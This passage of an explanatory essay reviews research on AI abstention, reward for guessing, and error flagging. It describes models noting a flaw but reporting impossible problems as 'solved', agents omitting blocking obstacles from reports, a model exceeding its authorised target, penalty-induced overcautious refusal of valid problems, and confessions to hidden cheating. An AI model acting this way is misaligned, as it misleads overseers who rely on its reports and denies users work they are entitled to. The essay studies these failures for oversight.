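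The guarantee's main weakness is that it assumes new situations resemble the calibration examples. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another with unfamiliar appliances. The guarantee is also an average, so the robot could fail most of the time in some rare kind of situation and still meet its target overall. When the only option it keeps is a wrong one, it acts without asking, and the person overseeing it may not notice the mistake. The method also relies on the person answering the robot's questions correctly, which Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments.

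Very low failure rates also require more examples. To guarantee 99.9% success, the researchers would need at least 999 labelled situations, because with fewer the rule would have to keep every option and the robot would always ask for help. The labelling would not take long, since 400 examples for a single decision took about an hour and a half. But they would have to repeat it whenever the robot's surroundings changed enough to break the assumption.

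### Why models guess

KnowNo applies an external threshold to a model. A model could also learn to abstain during training, but common scoring methods discourage this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent an answer for at least 20% of birthday questions, even if every statement in the text is true.

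Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". So even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The model in the first table would score 795 if it answered everything and 475 if it answered only when it was more than 90% sure, so its most careful version would get the lowest score.

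Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing false statements. They argue that adding a few special tests for false statements won't help much while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right then gains, on average,

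p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. The model in the table would then score −1,050 by answering everything, −50 by answering 800 questions and 250 by answering 500, so caution would pay.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of models' guessing comes from the way benchmarks are scored. To measure that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. The proposal also can't remove errors that a model is confident about.

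### Questions that have no answer

Researchers usually test abstention with questions that nobody could answer properly, because they then know that abstaining is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or ask about events after the model's training. The researchers also deleted the facts needed to solve some mathematics and science questions.

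Researchers tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained from answering when it should have. Size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had similar average results. Models that answered more accurately were better at abstaining on some datasets and worse on others.

In the best-known result, training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average. The researchers compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where such training helps most. When facts had been removed from a problem, the reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the problem using it.

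Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on the answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test. Training snapshots of Tülu, another model family, point to a possible cause. Abstention improved on most kinds of question while the model learned from examples and human preferences, then fell when developers rewarded it for answers a program could check. Such rewards favour a definite answer over a doubtful one, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

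The models often seemed to have detected the problem, since their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but don't abstain when it can't. If so, developers may only need to make models better at reporting unsolvable problems, not at detecting them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them decline many more answerable questions, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

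The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, both small enough for outside researchers to run. A language model judged whether each reply counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time in a sample. More importantly, all the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their results may not hold for 2026 models. Some of the best recent evidence comes from engineering problems.

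### Impossible problems marked as solved

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Shaoliang Yang and Jun Wang tested 14 models, most of them recent, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the researchers made the other physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Two independent computer methods confirmed every answer and every impossibility.

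One pair of problems describes a beam on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. Under the stated loads, the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the same end moving down by 2.84 mm. Models had to finish each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and they weren't told that a problem might be faulty. The researchers counted a problem as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

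Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 impossible versions. Three older Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, rejected 7, 3 and 2 of them, respectively. Most models hardly ever rejected a valid problem. The exception was the open model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, always on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

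Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". On a beam problem, for example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the beam's behaviour, ignored the reading, and gave the solution for a lifted end.

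An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning and might find the corrected answer useful, but a program that read only the status would pass the numbers on. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the running text, not in the part meant for software. Eight of the 12 failures came from the beam-and-gauge problems, where it is natural to ignore a bad reading, so other kinds of problem might produce fewer failures.

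Older models also tended to fail in ways that would mislead an engineer. In 14 of the 30 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have revealed the flaw, but it wrongly took the gauge reading as proof that the end of the beam had stayed down. Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw in 8 of its 23 failures, but in 5 of those 8 it gave numbers for a state that can't exist.

### Changing the label

Yang and Wang then retested four of the models with a different reporting form. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell the models to look for defects. The table compares the two forms on the same problems. Each pair of figures gives the result for the original form first, then the new one.

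| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose significantly in every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three of the four solved fewer valid problems with the new form, and for Sonnet 5.5 it did slightly more harm than good. Because the researchers changed the label and asked for a reason at the same time, the result doesn't show which change mattered. Asking for a defect may also have prompted some models to check for one. Opus 4.8 had left most of the flaws it missed unmentioned, yet it rejected all 30 flawed problems with the new form.

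The retest also showed that the scores were unstable. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs. About a day later, with the original form and unchanged instructions, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had altered the model it was serving or whether the model varied more than the three runs had shown. Either explanation makes an overseer's past experience a less reliable guide to how often a system will flag a problem.

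### Asking only whether the task is possible

The 11 contradictory replies could have come from models that weren't sure enough of their calculations to reject the problem. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested this explanation on 12 models. They set the load on a beam, or the speed of a spinning disk, a known amount above or below the point where the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. In separate questions, they asked each model to calculate that point.

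Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received, including some only 0.01% over the limit, and rejected no valid ones. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected at most 2 of the 20 impossible beams in the main test. Poor calculation can't explain why they accepted loads 10% or 30% above the collapse load, because their typical error in calculating the limit was no more than 0.014%.

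An ambiguity in the problem explains some of these results. The text didn't say which of two beam sections sets the strength at the middle support, and most of the impossible beams would hold if it were the stronger one. But when Yang and Wang stated the rule and said the figures were exact, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20. In 13 of those replies, it stated that the design was infeasible but reported "solved".

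A much simpler question worked better. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give a full answer, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed could be reached. Gemini rejected all 20 of the impossible beams it received, and neither model rejected a valid design in response to this question. Yang and Wang suggest asking a model whether a task is possible before asking it to do the task, but they haven't tested this in a real workflow. The question also has to identify what might be wrong, and "Can this beam carry this load?" is easier to write in advance than a question that would reveal every possible fault in a contract.

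Other remedies were less dependable. Giving each part of the answer its own status helped Opus 5 on the original beams but had no consistent effect on new designs. A programming tool made no detectable difference to its rejections. In 22 of the 28 cases it wrongly accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

The researchers also tried a version of Kalai and colleagues' penalty, giving one point for a right answer, deducting nine for a wrong one and giving none for "cannot solve". Under this rule, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and no valid ones. But Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model rejected 16 of 20 valid beams. Stating a penalty can make a model more careful or merely more reluctant to answer, and distinguishing the two requires a test that includes valid problems. The researchers changed the instructions but not the training,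 so the experiment provides little evidence of how a model trained under such penalties would behave.

### Confessions and unreported obstacles

An agent that works alone for hours has to report both whether the task was possible and what went wrong along the way. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its main answer with a "confession" listing any instructions it had broken or shortcuts it had taken. To remove the incentive to hide faults, they rewarded the confession only for honesty and never reduced the main answer's reward because of anything the model admitted.

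In tests designed to provoke a model into cheating, breaking instructions and making false claims, the model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed. Training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method suits cases where a model has evidence of its own misconduct, but a model can't report an error it hasn't detected, such as a reversed clause in a translation.

Better models don't necessarily report their own limits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to report an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its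 coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

The effect of the instructions suggests that the models had usually detected the obstacle but left it out of the report, much as Opus 5 detected impossible loads but reported "solved". This is easier to fix than a failure to detect the obstacle. But a business that uses the same model through its own software may not have those instructions. Its overseers would then get fewer reports of problems after an upgrade and might conclude that less was going wrong.

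OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model can pass this test by stopping at the right point and still mislead its overseer about how far it got.

### Whether better models flag more of their errors

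Among the 14 models in Yang and Wang's first study, those that solved more problems generally rejected more impossible ones (rank correlation 0.70). The models that rejected every impossible problem were among the strongest of 2026. These results are more encouraging for overseers than earlier ones. Models from 2020 to 2023 avoided fewer questions as they developed, and AbstentionBench found almost no benefit from model size.

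The link between competence and rejecting impossible problems is loose, though. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. Upgrades within one company's range are even less reassuring. Opus 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappeared on retesting. Sonnet 5.5's lead over Sonnet 5 held, but the retest result was based on only ten pairs of problems, and Sonnet 5 gave no reply in three of them. Competence seems to help a model detect that something is wrong, but whether the model reports it depends at least as much on its training and on the form it has to fill in. People can change both without making the model more capable.

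Nearly all of these tests also use faults that somebody planted in the task. Overseers usually worry more about errors the system makes itself. These are harder to flag because a system can correct the errors it recognises, leaving only those it missed, and this effect gets stronger as systems improve. Suppose a translation system makes 100 errors in a set of contracts and can recognise 80 of them when it rereads its work. One version delivers the contracts with those 80 errors flagged, while a better version corrects them before delivery. Both leave 20 unflagged errors, but the share of delivered errors with no warning rises from 20% to 100%.

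The office is better off with the second version because it doesn't have to make 80 corrections. But the office can no longer see where the translator struggled, unless the translator reports the errors it has already fixed.
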